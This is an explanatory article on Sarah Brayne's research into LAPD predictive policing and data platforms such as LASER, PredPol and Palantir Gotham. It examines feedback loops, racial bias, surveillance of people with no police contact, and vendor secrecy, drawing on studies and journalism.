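# Sarah Brayne on algorithmic accountability and bias in police technology

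## Who is Sarah Brayne, and what did she see inside the Los Angeles police?

Sarah Brayne is a sociologist at Stanford University who studies how police departments collect data on people and what officers do with it. She is known for several years of fieldwork inside the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD), the third-largest local force in the United States, while it was buying software to rank people and places by their risk of crime. The work drew her into the debate on algorithmic accountability, which concerns whether outsiders can find out how an automated system reaches its results, check it for bias, and hold someone responsible for its mistakes. This is hard in policing, where a mistake can lead to a stop or an arrest and the person stopped may never learn that software played a part.

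Brayne is Canadian. She earned her first degree at the University of British Columbia and her doctorate in sociology at Princeton, then held a postdoctoral position at Microsoft Research. She taught for some years at the University of Texas at Austin, where she helped found a program that brings college classes into prisons. She is now an associate professor at Stanford, according to Stanford University's *Sarah Brayne*. On the podcast Probable Causation's *Bonus Episode 7* (2021), she said she became interested in the subject because the United States imprisons people at about eight times Canada's rate. Many scholars were already studying prisons, so she chose to study the police, whom people encounter before they reach prison.

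Brayne published her Los Angeles research in the article *Big Data Surveillance* (*American Sociological Review*, 2017) and the book *Predict and Surveil* (Oxford University Press, 2020).

### The terms and the three systems

On *Big Data Policing*, an episode of the statistics podcast Stats + Stories, Brayne defined predictive policing broadly, as the use of historical data to estimate where crime is more likely to occur or who is more likely to be involved. The definition doesn't cover what officers do with the estimate, such as sending a patrol car or knocking on a door. Person-based prediction ranks individuals, and police departments typically use it for violent crime. Place-based prediction ranks locations, and the software used for it in Los Angeles forecast property crime, such as burglary and car theft.

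She also distinguishes two kinds of surveillance, as she explained to the sociology department at UBC, her old university. Directed surveillance means watching people and places the police already consider risky, and her example is predictive policing. Dragnet surveillance means collecting data on everyone. License plate readers, for example, photograph every passing car and record the time and place. In practice the two overlap. Someone who has never dealt with an officer can end up in police files because a brother or a housemate is a person of interest.

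Three LAPD systems recur in her work. Operation LASER, which ran from 2011 to 2019, assigned points to individuals and marked places for attention. PredPol, commercial software the department used from 2012 to April 2020, marked 500-by-500-foot boxes on a map where it forecast property crime. Palantir Gotham, which the department began using in 2011, joins the LAPD's separate data sources into one searchable system.

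### The fieldwork

Brayne first considered studying police departments in Chicago, New York and Los Angeles. She had learned from exploratory research that many departments that claimed to use advanced analytics did not, but these three were large and well funded enough to be doing so. She chose Los Angeles as a leading-edge department whose practices might spread to others, and she has never presented it as typical.

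Brayne had no contacts in the Los Angeles police and had never visited the city. On This is Democracy's *Big Data and Policing* (2021), a podcast from her university in Texas, she recalled asking the Center for Policing Equity, which pairs researchers with police departments, for an introduction. The introduction led to one meeting, with a captain, so she moved to Los Angeles for six weeks. She had deliberately aimed high because she thought permission would pass down the ranks more easily than up. At the end of the meeting, she asked whether anyone could take her on patrol. A ride-along is in effect an interview of seven or eight hours, and she came away with more names. She then called those people, a method sociologists call snowball sampling. Between calls, she loitered in station hallways until somebody asked if she was lost. Officers feared that a journalist would write a hit piece,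 so she stressed that she was a student and that nothing she wrote would appear for years.

Published figures for the fieldwork vary, mostly because they count different things. In the 2017 paper, Brayne reports interviews and observations with 75 people over two and a half years, with between one and five follow-up interviews for 31 of them. *The Emergence of Big Data Policing*, her short brief on that paper, dates this work from March 2013 to August 2015. The law professor Christopher Slobogin, in his review for Jotwell, notes that the book covers 2013 to 2018, a period that includes follow-up as well as fieldwork. The Benton Institute's news summary, *A rare look inside LAPD's use of data*, reports more than 100 interviews, which is consistent with 75 people and at least 31 follow-ups, a total of at least 106.

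Most of Brayne's 75 interviewees worked for the LAPD, as patrol officers, detectives, commanders or civilian analysts. She also talked to people at the county sheriff's department, a regional intelligence center, Palantir and PredPol. About half her interviewees would not let her record, so she took notes. On patrol she typed them on her phone, because everyone else was on a phone too. She showed drafts to some of the people described in them and asked them to correct the facts. They mostly accepted her descriptions but disputed her conclusions. One captain insisted that nobody was in the department's system without having had some contact with the police. When she raised license plate readers, he called them an exception, but she thought they represented the trend.

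Work of this kind is good at showing how what an organization's members do differs from what it announces. In Brayne's first interview, a captain boasted of the department's technology. The Intercept's *How the LAPD and Palantir Use Data to Justify Racist Policing* (2021) recounts that on the ride-along that followed, the officer carried PredPol's forecasts on a sheet of paper because the laptop in the car could barely load a web browser. Brayne was also lucky that the LAPD's divisions adopted the new tools in different years, which let her observe some divisions before and after the change.

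That comparison shows how routines changed, but not whether crime fell or whether the gap between Black and white residents' chances of being stopped widened. Measuring those effects would require crime and stop records from similar areas with and without the software, and Brayne's study is entirely qualitative. On Stats + Stories, she acknowledged how hard it is to attribute any change to one intervention rather than to everything else happening at the time. Her paper cites two evaluations, one of LASER and one of PredPol. Both found reductions in crime, and both had authors with a stake in the system: LASER's designers in one case, and co-founders and stockholders of PredPol in the other.

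She also saw events only from the police side. She did not interview the people whom officers stopped, and she was seldom there when a detective knocked on the wrong door. On a question that matters particularly to lawyers, she shows that the new data make it easier for police to practice "parallel construction", which means building a second trail of evidence to hide how an investigation really began. But she leaves to future research whether they do so, as Galoob points out in *Nightmarish Implements*, a review of the book.

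Her wording has sometimes gone beyond these limits. In 2017 she called the effect of big data surveillance on inequality "an open empirical question". In her later book she wrote of big data that "as currently used it increases inequality while appearing to be objective". The later claim may well be right, and she describes plausible ways it could happen, but she could not measure the increase through more years of the same kind of observation.

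### Why the department turned to data

The Los Angeles police turned to data partly because of scandals. In 1991, a bystander filmed officers beating Rodney King, a Black motorist. Later in the decade, more than 25 officers were investigated or charged in the Rampart scandal, which centered on an anti-gang unit, and courts overturned more than 100 criminal cases. Stone, Foglesong and Cole (2009) write in *Policing Los Angeles Under a Consent Decree* that in May 2000 the US Justice Department announced it had the evidence to sue the city over a pattern of police misconduct. The city settled by entering a consent decree, an agreement that a court enforces as an order. Brayne writes that the decree lasted from 2001 to 2009.

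The decree required, among other things, a new data system, TEAMS II, to help managers spot officers who posed a risk. The department was therefore using data to assess its own employees some years before LASER scored anyone on the street. Brayne argues that the decree's effects went well beyond personnel, and that it left a general habit of sharing information and using data to make decisions. According to di Bella (2020), in *Book Review*, the book lists the decree among the pressures that made officers keen on "getting people in the system".

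Other developments also pushed the Los Angeles police toward using data. William Bratton, who became chief in 2002, had already used crime statistics to manage New York's police. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the federal government gave local forces money for intelligence work. Then, after a 2011 Supreme Court ruling on overcrowded prisons, California made local agencies responsible for supervising many released prisoners. This added about 500 people each month in Los Angeles County, and the agencies wanted a way to sort them by risk.

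Brayne has called her research as a whole, not just the part about the decree, "a cautionary tale". She was addressing reformers who, after the protests of 2020, proposed data as the solution to almost anything wrong with the police. They suggested automating decisions to address officers' bias and using algorithms to allocate what was left of shrinking budgets. On This is Democracy, she called the hope of solving social problems with technology "kind of a false promise".

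The decree illustrates her worry well, since a remedy for police abuse increased the demand for data, which later extended far beyond the police. It is weaker evidence that such remedies fail, because Brayne does not evaluate whether TEAMS II restrained bad officers, and she thinks that data could help to "police the police". She also sees some merit in the reformers' theory that better information might make officers fairer, since people rely on stereotypes most when they know little and must decide quickly. But she told Probable Causation that she had not been able to see this happen in practice.

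### The locators that nobody had turned on

On that first ride-along, the sergeant stopped at a vacant house and typed into his laptop that he had arrived. Brayne had picked this department for its technology, so she was puzzled to see him enter his location by hand. She asked whether the car could report where it was, and he said it could. Every patrol car had an automatic locator that could send its position every five seconds, but the locators were off because the officers' union objected to them.

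She has retold the story on several podcasts, usually without saying what happened later. According to a note in the 2017 paper, after long negotiations the department turned on the locators in its Central Bureau, one of four bureaus, in March 2015.

Officers also resisted outside the union. They stalled, tore the antennas for voice-recording equipment off their cars, and called one another on their own phones because the dispatch channel leaves an official record. Some fed false information into the systems that tracked them. Patrol officers resisted more than managers did, and Brayne came to see this as a labor issue, with employees who thought their bosses were tightening control and software was devaluing what they knew. One group bought their captain a Ouija board to mock his faith in algorithms. A sergeant told Brayne, "I already know where the crime's at," and most patrol officers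 said something similar about the forecasts.

Brayne was struck by a double standard. Civilians who object to surveillance often hear that people with nothing to hide have nothing to fear, and that the data speak for themselves. By her account, that confidence disappeared when the data were about the police. Officers saw their own evasions as a natural reaction to being watched, but would have taken the same behavior in a civilian as a sign of guilt. They also had a union to fight for them, unlike most of the people in their databases.

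Brayne concludes from this that nobody should assume data are neutral or that the powerful will never misuse them. She calls data "fundamentally social" because, as she told her university's magazine, Life & Letters (2020), people decide what to collect, on whom and for what purpose. She uses the term "tech-washing", which she did not coin, for passing a biased judgment through numbers or software until it looks objective.

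A car's position is one of the plainest facts a police department can record, and no officer seems to have complained that the locators' readings would be wrong. Officers worried about what managers would do with them. Their worry is good evidence that data give power to whoever holds them, and that police officers understand this well. We can learn little from it about whether the crime records used in a forecast are biased, which needs separate evidence.

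### Her public statements, 2017 to 2023

Brayne made most of her public comments on police technology within a few years of the book, while the LAPD was dropping two of the three systems she had studied.

- September 2017: CNN's technology pages cover her research on the LAPD and Palantir, in an article that The Society Pages, a sociology site, passed on to its readers.
- 2020: she appears on Stats + Stories during the protests over police violence, and publishes an op-ed in the *Los Angeles Times*.
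- January 2021: she discusses the book with The Intercept.
- February 2021: Probable Causation and This is Democracy release their interviews a day apart. The conversation with UBC Sociology appears to date from the same year.
- 2023: she gives a presentation to state legislators in New Mexico.

A web search found nothing by her on the subject from 2024 to 2026, though it could easily have missed a talk or a local interview. Her current project at Stanford is about aging, health and mortality among people who have been through the criminal legal system.

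## Why does she say that biased data makes police predictions confirm themselves?

Brayne argues that police predictions confirm themselves because officers collect the data behind them. Officers record whom they stop and what they find, and predictions based on those records guide where they look next. They find more there because they look more, so the new records seem to confirm the prediction. She calls this a feedback loop, or a self-fulfilling prophecy. On This is Democracy, she said it can escalate until risk scores no longer reflect what people actually do.

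The loop can start without bias, since a chance difference in the records is enough. Bias matters because it affects who starts with more recorded crime. Brayne thinks the starting records are skewed partly because police see crimes in public more easily than crimes in private, and partly because people who distrust the police report fewer crimes. She also cites research finding that police give Black communities more attention than rates of drug use and crime would explain.

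### Points for being stopped

Operation LASER, short for Los Angeles' Strategic Extraction and Restoration, was based on the idea that a few people commit most violent crime. In a poor division with a long history of crime, three officers and a civilian analyst used arrest reports, traffic citations and field interview cards, the forms that officers fill out when they stop someone, to draw up a ranked list of "chronic offenders". A person got five points each for a violent criminal history, known gang affiliation, a prior arrest with a handgun, and being on parole or probation. Every contact with the police added one point.

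Brayne asked an officer for examples of why he stopped people with high scores. The officer described a man stopped one day for jaywalking and the next for failing to signal. "So that's two points," he said. Brayne (2023) used the same quotation in *Predictive Policing*, a set of slides for New Mexico legislators.

Suppose two people are on probation, so each starts at 5 points, and they behave identically all year. Officers stop one of them every month and the other only once. Under the last rule, the first ends the year with 17 points and the second with 6. The first person's 12 stops add more points than a violent history and a handgun arrest would together.

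This gap shows only that the score partly measures police attention. For the predictions to confirm themselves, a high score must also lead to more stops. Reshanov (2020), in *How Bias Sneaks into Big-Data Policing*, writes that the department's databases produced a daily list of the twelve "worst" offenders in each division, whom officers were more likely to approach. The bulletins about them were informational, and the people listed were not necessarily wanted for anything. An officer told Brayne that undercover units watched some of the highest scorers every day. On ride-alongs, she learned of men with high scores whom police stopped three or four times a day without a warrant or any sign of a crime.

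Under the formula, being stopped always raises a person's score. It is less clear how much a higher score led to more stops, because Brayne observed this effect but did not count the stops. Evidence from another department suggests that the effect can be large. The Markup (2021), a news outlet that investigates technology, recounts a *Tampa Bay Times* investigation of the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, which kept a list of people it expected to commit crimes. Deputies checked on these people more than 12,500 times, and at least one in ten of them was a minor.

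### What an 80 percent rearrest rate can prove

When Brayne asked people in the LAPD how they knew the point system worked, they told her that police rearrested about 80 percent of the people on the list within five years. They took this as proof that the list identified the right people. On This is Democracy, she said that other audiences see the same figure as evidence that the predictions confirm themselves.

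Either explanation would produce a high number. People with gun arrests who are on parole often get arrested again, whether or not anyone has scored them. But someone officers stop several times a week is also more likely to be arrested for drugs or an old warrant than someone they leave alone. The figure doesn't distinguish these cases, and it has no comparison group.

A researcher could follow many pairs of people ranked twelfth and thirteenth in their division. The two would usually have similar records, but only the person ranked twelfth would appear on the daily list. If the people on the list had more arrests, being on it probably made a difference. Extra arrests for drug possession would suggest that officers were finding offenses because they stopped people more, while extra arrests for robberies that victims had reported would suggest that closer watching was catching people who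 did serious harm.

Testing whether the scores were accurate would require a different study in which analysts scored people but kept the scores from patrol officers. If high scorers still turned up more often as suspects in crimes that victims reported, the scores would have predicted something besides police attention. Even that result wouldn't settle whether the program was worth having. Reshanov asks whether it is more efficient to stop a person dozens of times before catching him doing something illegal.

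### A score in place of a reason

Brayne's example of tech-washing also involves a stop. An officer who says he stopped a man because of his race admits to something unlawful. On Probable Causation, she pointed out that saying the man had a high risk score sounds less troubling, even if the score is partly a proxy for race.

A high score was not a legal ground for a stop either. Brayne notes that a place on the list did not amount to reasonable suspicion, the standard police must meet to detain someone briefly. The jaywalking, a minor offense, gave the officer his legal ground, and the score explained why he was watching that man and not the many other people who jaywalk.

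One officer told her that the division had adopted points partly to comply with federal rules against targeting people by race, and partly to avoid seeming to compile a file of gang members. He said they were "trying to cover and make sure everything is right on the front end". This could be an admission of tech-washing, but a department accused of profiling might also reasonably want a written rule that applies to everyone.

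To choose between these readings, we would need to know whether Black and Latino residents got more points than white residents who had behaved the same way. Brayne gives good reasons to expect that they did, but she did not have the scores by race. In Chicago, the *Sun-Times* obtained a similar list of people at risk of committing gun violence or becoming its victims. According to The Markup, the newspaper found that 85 percent of those with the highest scores were Black men, some of whom had no violent record. Some of this disparity could reflect a real difference in exposure to gun violence.

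### How the loop works for places

PredPol had no list of people. It used the type, place and time of past crimes, and it assumed that one crime raises the risk of another nearby for a while, much as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. The published formula for the expected rate of crime in an area at time *t* is:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the area's usual rate of crime. The sum adds a boost for each past crime, where tᵢ is the time of that crime. The size of the boost depends on θ, and ω sets how quickly it fades. Officers received a printed map of the highest-risk boxes at the start of a shift, and their supervisors encouraged them to go there when they had no calls to answer.

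In another invented example, suppose that districts A and B have the same amount of crime, but past records show 60 crimes in A and 40 in B, and police learn of a crime only when a patrol finds it. If the department divides its patrols 60/40 and every patrol finds crime at the same rate, the next 100 records will also split 60/40, so the error remains, with more data appearing to support it. If the department instead sends every patrol to the district with more records, the next 100 will all come from A. District A will then have 160 of the 200 records, or 80 percent, and 87 percent after another round.

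In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) built a formal model of this process. The model is an urn with balls of two colors, one color for each of two districts. Each day someone draws a ball, puts it back, and sends an officer to the matching district. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that color goes into the urn.

When the districts have equal crime, the long-run share of each color is random, with a probability distribution that depends only on the starting balls. In the example above, that distribution is Beta(60, 40), so the average result is 60/40, but one run might settle near 55 percent and another near 65. The process does not correct itself toward the true share of 50 percent.

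The problem gets worse when crime rates differ between districts. Ensign and colleagues proved that if an officer has a 10 percent chance of finding crime in one district and an 11 percent chance in the other, the model ends up sending the officer to the second district essentially every day. They define a fair allocation as patrols in proportion to crime, which would give the second district only about 52 percent of patrols.

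Both results assume that the data contain only crimes officers discover themselves. Residents also report crimes, including in districts with few patrols. Ensign and colleagues found that adding these reports weakens the loop but does not remove it. Their formula implies that the improvement can be large. In the example with 10 and 11 percent, giving reports half the weight sends 53.6 percent of patrols to the second district, when the correct share is 52.4 percent. If the districts have equal crime, accurate reports eventually eliminate the starting error.

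Their simulation of PredPol itself, using drug data from Oakland, was less reassuring because the forecasts still seemed prone to run away even with many reported crimes. As a repair, they proposed that if police go to a district 90 percent of the time, the department should discard 90 percent of the crimes officers discover there before updating the forecast. With this change, the simulated forecasts stayed close to the correct rates. A software company could therefore weaken the loop, provided that residents' reports are accurate.

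### The case that data could reduce bias

Some of Brayne's own fieldwork supports the reformers' theory that better information would make officers fairer. A supervisor told her that with crime so low, people overreacted to clusters of three or four incidents because they "cannot sort out what's noise". On one ride-along, a sergeant drove to a PredPol forecast box because its location struck him as odd. He did not think of the area as high-crime and would not have gone there out of habit.

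Brayne did not see data reduce bias in practice, but this is only weak evidence that it never did, because a modest fall in biased stops would be almost impossible for someone riding along in a patrol car to notice.

### What the tests of PredPol found

Most of the evidence on the loop concerns PredPol. In Los Angeles, the software used reported crimes rather than arrests, which removes one source of bias, because an officer who arrests people too readily does not create a burglary report. But accounts of Brayne's argument often describe a different system. Reshanov, for example, illustrates the loop with an algorithm that uses the locations of past arrests.

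Arrests would be a worse guide. Jany (2022), in *Researchers use AI to predict crime, biased policing in major U.S. cities*, describes a study of eight cities, including Los Angeles, by Ishanu Chattopadhyay of the University of Chicago and colleagues. When crime rose in wealthy neighborhoods, arrests there increased, while arrests in poorer neighborhoods fell. More crime in poor neighborhoods did not reliably lead to more arrests. The researchers saw this as a sign of biased enforcement. The pattern also suggests that arrest figures depend heavily on where a department puts its effort.

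Crime reports are also incomplete. Brayne cites estimates that victims fail to report from less than 17 percent to more than 68 percent of crimes, depending on the offense. She notes that forecasts are least biased for crimes that people usually report, such as car theft. It is unclear which way unequal reporting skews the data. Brayne stresses that people who distrust the police report less, which would hide crime in the neighborhoods she worries about. But Sankin, a reporter at The Markup, told Hickey in *Surya Mattu and Aaron Sankin on the perils of crime prediction algorithms* that federal surveys have repeatedly found Black, Latino and low-income people reporting crimes at higher rates. He added that crime reports include some offenses that officers come across on patrol, so using them does not completely remove the feedback loop.

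Some departments made the problem worse by forecasting drug crime, because records of drug crime depend heavily on where police search. PredPol said it advised against this, but its software made nearly 9,600 drug-related predictions for Piscataway, New Jersey, according to The Markup.

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analyzed arrests from the only randomized test here, which ran in three LAPD divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes chosen by either the algorithm or a human crime analyst. The source was assigned at random, and the officers did not know which it was. Across 510 test days, the researchers found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between algorithm days and analyst days, either in whole divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40).

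Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's boxes as in the analysts' boxes, but the algorithm's boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions. In the third, Foothill, they were lower in the algorithm's boxes, at 8.5 percent compared with 14.9 percent in the analysts' boxes.

This is useful evidence that the software did not make arrests more racially skewed than human analysts did. It doesn't show that either was fair, since both could have sent officers to the wrong places. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the arrests were biased, and they had no data on stops that didn't lead to an arrest. The design was also poorly suited to detecting a loop that builds up over months, because algorithm days and analyst days were mixed in the same divisions. If patrols distorted the crime records, the distortion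 would have affected both kinds of map. PredPol's founders, who had a stake in the result, carried out the research.

A separate 2018 study, led by one of those founders, estimated that if Indianapolis had used the software, Latino residents would have been patrolled two to four times as much as white residents. The researchers found a way to reduce the gap, but it made the predictions somewhat less accurate. PredPol's chief executive told The Markup that the company did not adopt the change because it would reduce protection for the neighborhoods with the most victims.

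The Markup investigated real predictions on a much larger scale. Its reporters obtained millions of them from an unsecured server they found through a page on the LAPD's website. They compared 5.9 million predictions for 38 cities and counties, from 2018 to early 2021, with census data on areas of roughly 600 to 3,000 people. In 32 of the 38 places, the areas with the most predictions had a higher share of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. In 28, the areas with the fewest had a higher share of white residents. In one mostly white part of Northridge, in Los Angeles, every prediction fell on a block where almost everyone was Latino.

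PredPol replied that its software had no information on race, and that these areas got more boxes because their residents reported more crime. The Markup could not rule this out because it measured where the predictions fell, not how much crime actually occurred. The pattern also had exceptions, such as Farmers Branch, Texas, where many of the predictions were for places like shopping center parking lots in whiter, more affluent neighborhoods.

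The investigation found little sign that predictions led to police action, the next step in the loop. Eleven departments supplied arrest data, and none of the data showed a strong link between predictions and arrests. Sankin told Hickey that he believed the loop existed but could not say how large it was, because most departments would not reveal how officers had used the forecasts.

The reporters returned to the software, by then renamed Geolitica, in The Markup's *How we assessed the accuracy of predictive policing software* (2023). Fewer than 1 percent of its predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, were correct, according to *Prediction*, The Markup series that includes both investigations. A strong feedback loop should have made the forecasts look more accurate, because officers would have kept finding crimes in the predicted areas. But according to Plainfield's records, which may be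 incomplete, officers responded to less than 2 percent of the predictions, so the loop had little chance to start. In Los Angeles, officers spent less than a minute at most of the locations, according to the logs. Such short visits would seldom produce a new crime report, whereas under LASER a single stop was enough to add a point.

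## What does she object to in Palantir and other private vendors?

Brayne objects that private software lets police search data on people they have no reason to suspect, and that company secrecy keeps outsiders from checking how the software works or whether it is worth the price. Her main example is Palantir Gotham. Unlike PredPol, Gotham is mostly a search tool, although the officers who ran LASER also used it. Any bias in its results therefore comes more from whose data it holds and what its users assume than from a formula.

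### How Gotham worked

Palantir, founded in 2004, designed its Gotham platform for national defense, with some early money from the CIA's venture capital firm. Brayne writes that before the LAPD adopted it, staff searched one system for a criminal record, another for a license plate and a third for traffic citations. Gotham let them search all of these at once, along with crime reports, warrants, calls for service and field interview cards. Users could tag a person, car, address or phone number and link it to any other. The region had more than 1,300 trained users during her fieldwork.

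Police also used data from outside law enforcement, including foreclosures, toll passes, utility bills, social media, and records from repossession and collection agencies. Employees told Brayne they were working on adding hospital camera feeds, addresses from contact lens rebates, and the names and phone numbers of people who ordered from pizza chains, though she does not report that any of these were added. Much of the system was still patchy. On Probable Causation, she recalled that when a series of robberies reached a house in Santa Monica, which has its own police department, the LAPD had to phone that department for the information.

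Officers could also set alerts. An officer might draw a boundary on a map and have Gotham notify his phone whenever a new warrant, a particular car or a particular person turned up inside it. One captain imagined a detective investigating robberies of medical marijuana clinics, who could set an alert for anything involving marijuana, robbery and a six-foot Black man. Previously, police knew where someone was at a given moment only if they were following him, got a tip or ran into him. With alerts, the number of people they can watch depends much less on the number of officers.

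Brayne thinks the biggest changes are that police now hold data on people they have never dealt with, and that much of this data comes from institutions that have nothing to do with crime. She considers these changes more significant than LASER's points or PredPol's boxes, which she sees largely as quantifying what police already did.

### People who have never met an officer

Gotham can diagram a person's connections. Brayne got one of these diagrams from an officer and asked a Palantir employee to make an anonymous version, about a man called "Guy Cross". Lines run from him to cars, addresses, phone numbers and other people, and each line shows the connection, such as sibling, lover, housemate or co-worker. She calls the people around him a "secondary surveillance network". An officer can have Gotham track them automatically and send an alert when one of them next deals with the police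 or another government agency. According to CNN, a minor car accident with a gang member could be enough to create a link.

The diagram stops one step from Guy Cross, but users can extend it further. If each person were linked to ten new people, two steps would include 110 people and three steps 1,110. The people at the center of these webs are more likely to come from poor and minority neighborhoods, where police make more stops, so their relatives and friends are more likely to come from those neighborhoods too.

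License plate readers need no such link, since they photograph every car that passes. Over time, the stored readings can show where someone lives. An analyst told Brayne that a man's car was often parked near the same intersection at night, so his home or hideout was probably close by. The Intercept reports that police had also put a reader outside an emergency room. Friends who drop off an injured person often drive away right away, and police can use the plate to identify them, even if nothing else connects them to a crime.

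Two of Brayne's cases show why detectives value license plate readers. After a series of copper wire thefts, police searched for plates recorded near all three sites at the times of the thefts and found the car involved. In the other case, someone left a body in a remote spot near a tourist attraction. A plate reader there had recorded three plates around that time, from Utah, New Mexico and Compton, just south of Los Angeles. Police assumed the Compton car was the most likely to be involved. Its registered owner was listed in the state's gang database as a member of a gang at war with the victim's. That gave police grounds for a search warrant, and they made an arrest.

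The wire search produced strong evidence because few innocent drivers would have passed all three places at the right times. The murder investigation began with a hunch about where a killer would come from. The gang connection supported the hunch, but a gang database records whom police have paid attention to.

### From 140 million records to 13 people

Brayne watched a Palantir engineer run a search in which guesses mattered even more. The engineer was looking for a hypothetical man of average build in a black four-door sedan. He narrowed 140 million records to 2 million, then to 160,000, and then to 13 people. Along the way he assumed that the car was made between 2002 and 2005 and that the man was heavy-set, although the description was of a man of average build. He then checked which of the 13 had been arrested before.

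At most one of the 13 was the driver, so at least 12 were not. If either guess was wrong, all 13 could be innocent, and the list would look just as precise. If each guess independently has an 80 percent chance of being right, both will be right only 64 percent of the time, so more than one search in three would discard the real driver. Checking for arrests cannot put him back on the list. It only picks out the people police have dealt with before, which is another way for the feedback loop to start.

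The engineer said "I don't know" when Brayne asked him what happened if the system produced a false positive, meaning someone who fits the search but has done nothing wrong.

He may have thought, reasonably, that this was the department's responsibility. It was a demonstration, and detectives would normally check a person's story before making an arrest. But a detective handed 13 names may not know that somebody guessed the age of the car. A detective working from paper files would also have to guess, but he would know which guesses he had made.

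### Function creep and "nothing to hide"

Function creep is the use of data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. For example, police might find out where someone lives from the address she gave a pizza chain for a delivery. Brayne's largest example is a plan by Los Angeles County to give each resident a single identification number that would join records from law enforcement, social services, health care, mental health care and child services. County staff told her the aim was to improve services. She thinks it would also extend police reach into those agencies, whatever the intention. A county employee told her "Consent is anachronistic" when she raised possible legal limits on sharing data.

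She worries that people will avoid institutions that might pass on their data. Her earlier research found that people who had been stopped, arrested or imprisoned tended to avoid hospitals, banks, schools and formal jobs, all of which keep records. That makes her worry plausible for people who already have a history with the police, but she did not measure whether the LAPD's data sharing kept anyone away.

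Brayne rejects the argument that people with nothing to hide have nothing to fear. "That logic rests on the assumption of the infallible state," she told CNN. It would hold only if everyone who entered or searched the data did so without error or prejudice. One detective she met used a national database that showed how often other officers had looked up a name, and he treated repeated searches as a sign of guilt. "Just because you haven't been arrested doesn't mean you haven't been caught," he told her. But the earlier officers might have had poor reasons for searching, and each search would make the next officer more suspicious.

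She also cites a finding that Black Americans are seven times as likely as white Americans to be wrongly convicted of murder. This shows that the justice system's errors affect people unequally, but not that police databases caused any of them. Her argument refutes the claim that innocent people have nothing to fear, but it doesn't establish how often they are harmed. Someone who accepts that police make mistakes might still support these systems if the mistakes were rare and quickly corrected.

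### What the city paid for, and who could check

In her 2020 op-ed in the *Los Angeles Times*, Brayne wrote that the LAPD had paid Palantir more than $20 million between 2009 and 2018, with little evidence of benefit. She also argued that trade secrecy and nondisclosure agreements let police avoid the disclosure rules that normally apply to public bodies.

Even basic facts about the purchase were hard to establish. A captain told Brayne that the department had "dumped hundreds of thousands" into Palantir, far less than her total, though he may have meant only part of the spending. Mark Harris, who asked the LAPD for any audits or performance assessments of the software, noted that more than 1,500 officers had been trained on it by 2013. Yet in correspondence that MuckRock published as *Palantir Technologies reports and documents*, he wrote that he would have to find out separately how the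 department could use Palantir "without having a contract with the company".

Brayne's fieldwork suggests one reason for the lack of evidence. At trade conferences, she expected police to describe their problems and ask which products could help, but more often sales representatives demonstrated a military use of their software and asked whether police would like something similar. A department that buys a product this way has no clear goal to judge it against. One civilian employee complained that the LAPD kept collecting data in the hope that "something good will just happen".

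The best recent figures on benefits are for license plate readers, which other companies supply. They come from the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026). In August and September 2025, the LAPD's cameras read plates 210,568,103 times, about 3.5 million times a day in a city of almost four million people. Alerts from cameras inside patrol cars led officers to recover 337 stolen vehicles and make 74 arrests. In another 161 cases, officers confirmed that the plate matched the alert, but the car was not stolen.

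These benefits are real, and the figures understate them because they count only immediate alerts, not later searches like the one for the copper thieves. The inspector general also found that the department did not fully or accurately record what officers did after an alert. The public therefore knows far more about how much data the police collect than about what they gain from it.

### The case for Palantir

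Most of the LAPD employees who knew Palantir well praised it to Brayne, especially for responding quickly to what they wanted. "They catch bad guys during every training class," one sergeant said. Los Angeles covers almost 500 square miles, so detectives in different divisions can work on the same series of crimes without knowing it, and an alert can put them in touch. Officers can also check whether a neighbor has a registered gun before they search a house. Others in the department were less impressed. One sergeant said of the department's data analysis center, "Looks bitching, but it's worthless." Brayne herself found plate readers and similar tools "plainly useful" in many cases, according to Jotwell's review of her book.

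Palantir declined to comment to CNN in 2017, but its staff told Brayne about two safeguards. Access controls limit who can see which data, and permanent logs record what users do. In principle, these could make the use of Gotham easier to supervise than the use of paper files. A supervisor could find out who had looked up an ex-wife, or see that someone had assumed a suspect's car was made after 2001.

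Brayne answers that these features hardly matter if the LAPD never uses them. She blames the company, but she also puts much of the blame on governments, which have set few rules for using such software.

The department's record with plate readers supports her. Its policy requires periodic audits of who uses the data and why, but its Audit Division has issued only one report, in 2022. That audit found inactive accounts that were still open, and the department now closes such accounts every working day. Staff also check certain search terms each month, and in July 2025 they found no searches containing "immigration" or "ICE" (the federal immigration enforcement agency). But officers type their reasons into a free-text box, so anyone who wanted to hide a search made for immigration agents could write something else.

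### The vendors now

The LAPD kept using Palantir after LASER ended, as Galoob notes. More recently it has turned to Peregrine, a company founded in 2018. A report to the city council, in the Los Angeles Police Commission's *Transmittal for the 2022 Body-Worn Camera Policy and Implementation Program* (2026), describes Peregrine as the department's "overarching integration platform". Gotham had that role, but the description does not show whether the LAPD has stopped using it. Brayne's known comments on police technology predate the Peregrine contract.

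The Los Angeles Police Department's contract with Peregrine, *Professional Services Agreement* (2024), is on the city's website. It allows payments of up to $2,793,750, makes the city the sole owner of its data, bars Peregrine from selling the data and gives the city a right to audit. These terms address some of Brayne's complaints about secrecy, at least on paper. But the city awarded the contract without competitive bidding, saying the services were expert and temporary. The contract's stated purpose was to fight organized retail theft, and within two years the department was describing the platform in much broader terms. *Los Angeles Police Department*, a promotional case study by Peregrine, also describes the company's work for the division that tracks citywide crime trends. A separate purchase might cover that work, but it looks like function creep in the software as well as the data.

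Peregrine has close ties to Palantir. Firstenberg (2026) reports in *A company linked to Palantir sells controversial data analysis software* that Nick Noone, one of Peregrine's founders, spent more than five years at Palantir. He and his co-founder spent 18 months driving around the East Bay, near San Francisco, trying to sell their software to police departments. In 2026 investors valued the company at $6.8 billion. Peregrine (2025) announced that it supplies the San Francisco police department's new investigation center. In 2017, Brayne thought software like Palantir's might be too expensive for smaller departments. Brown reports in *Local Crime Fighting Gets Anduril-ized* that companies now sell such software to public safety agencies of all sizes.

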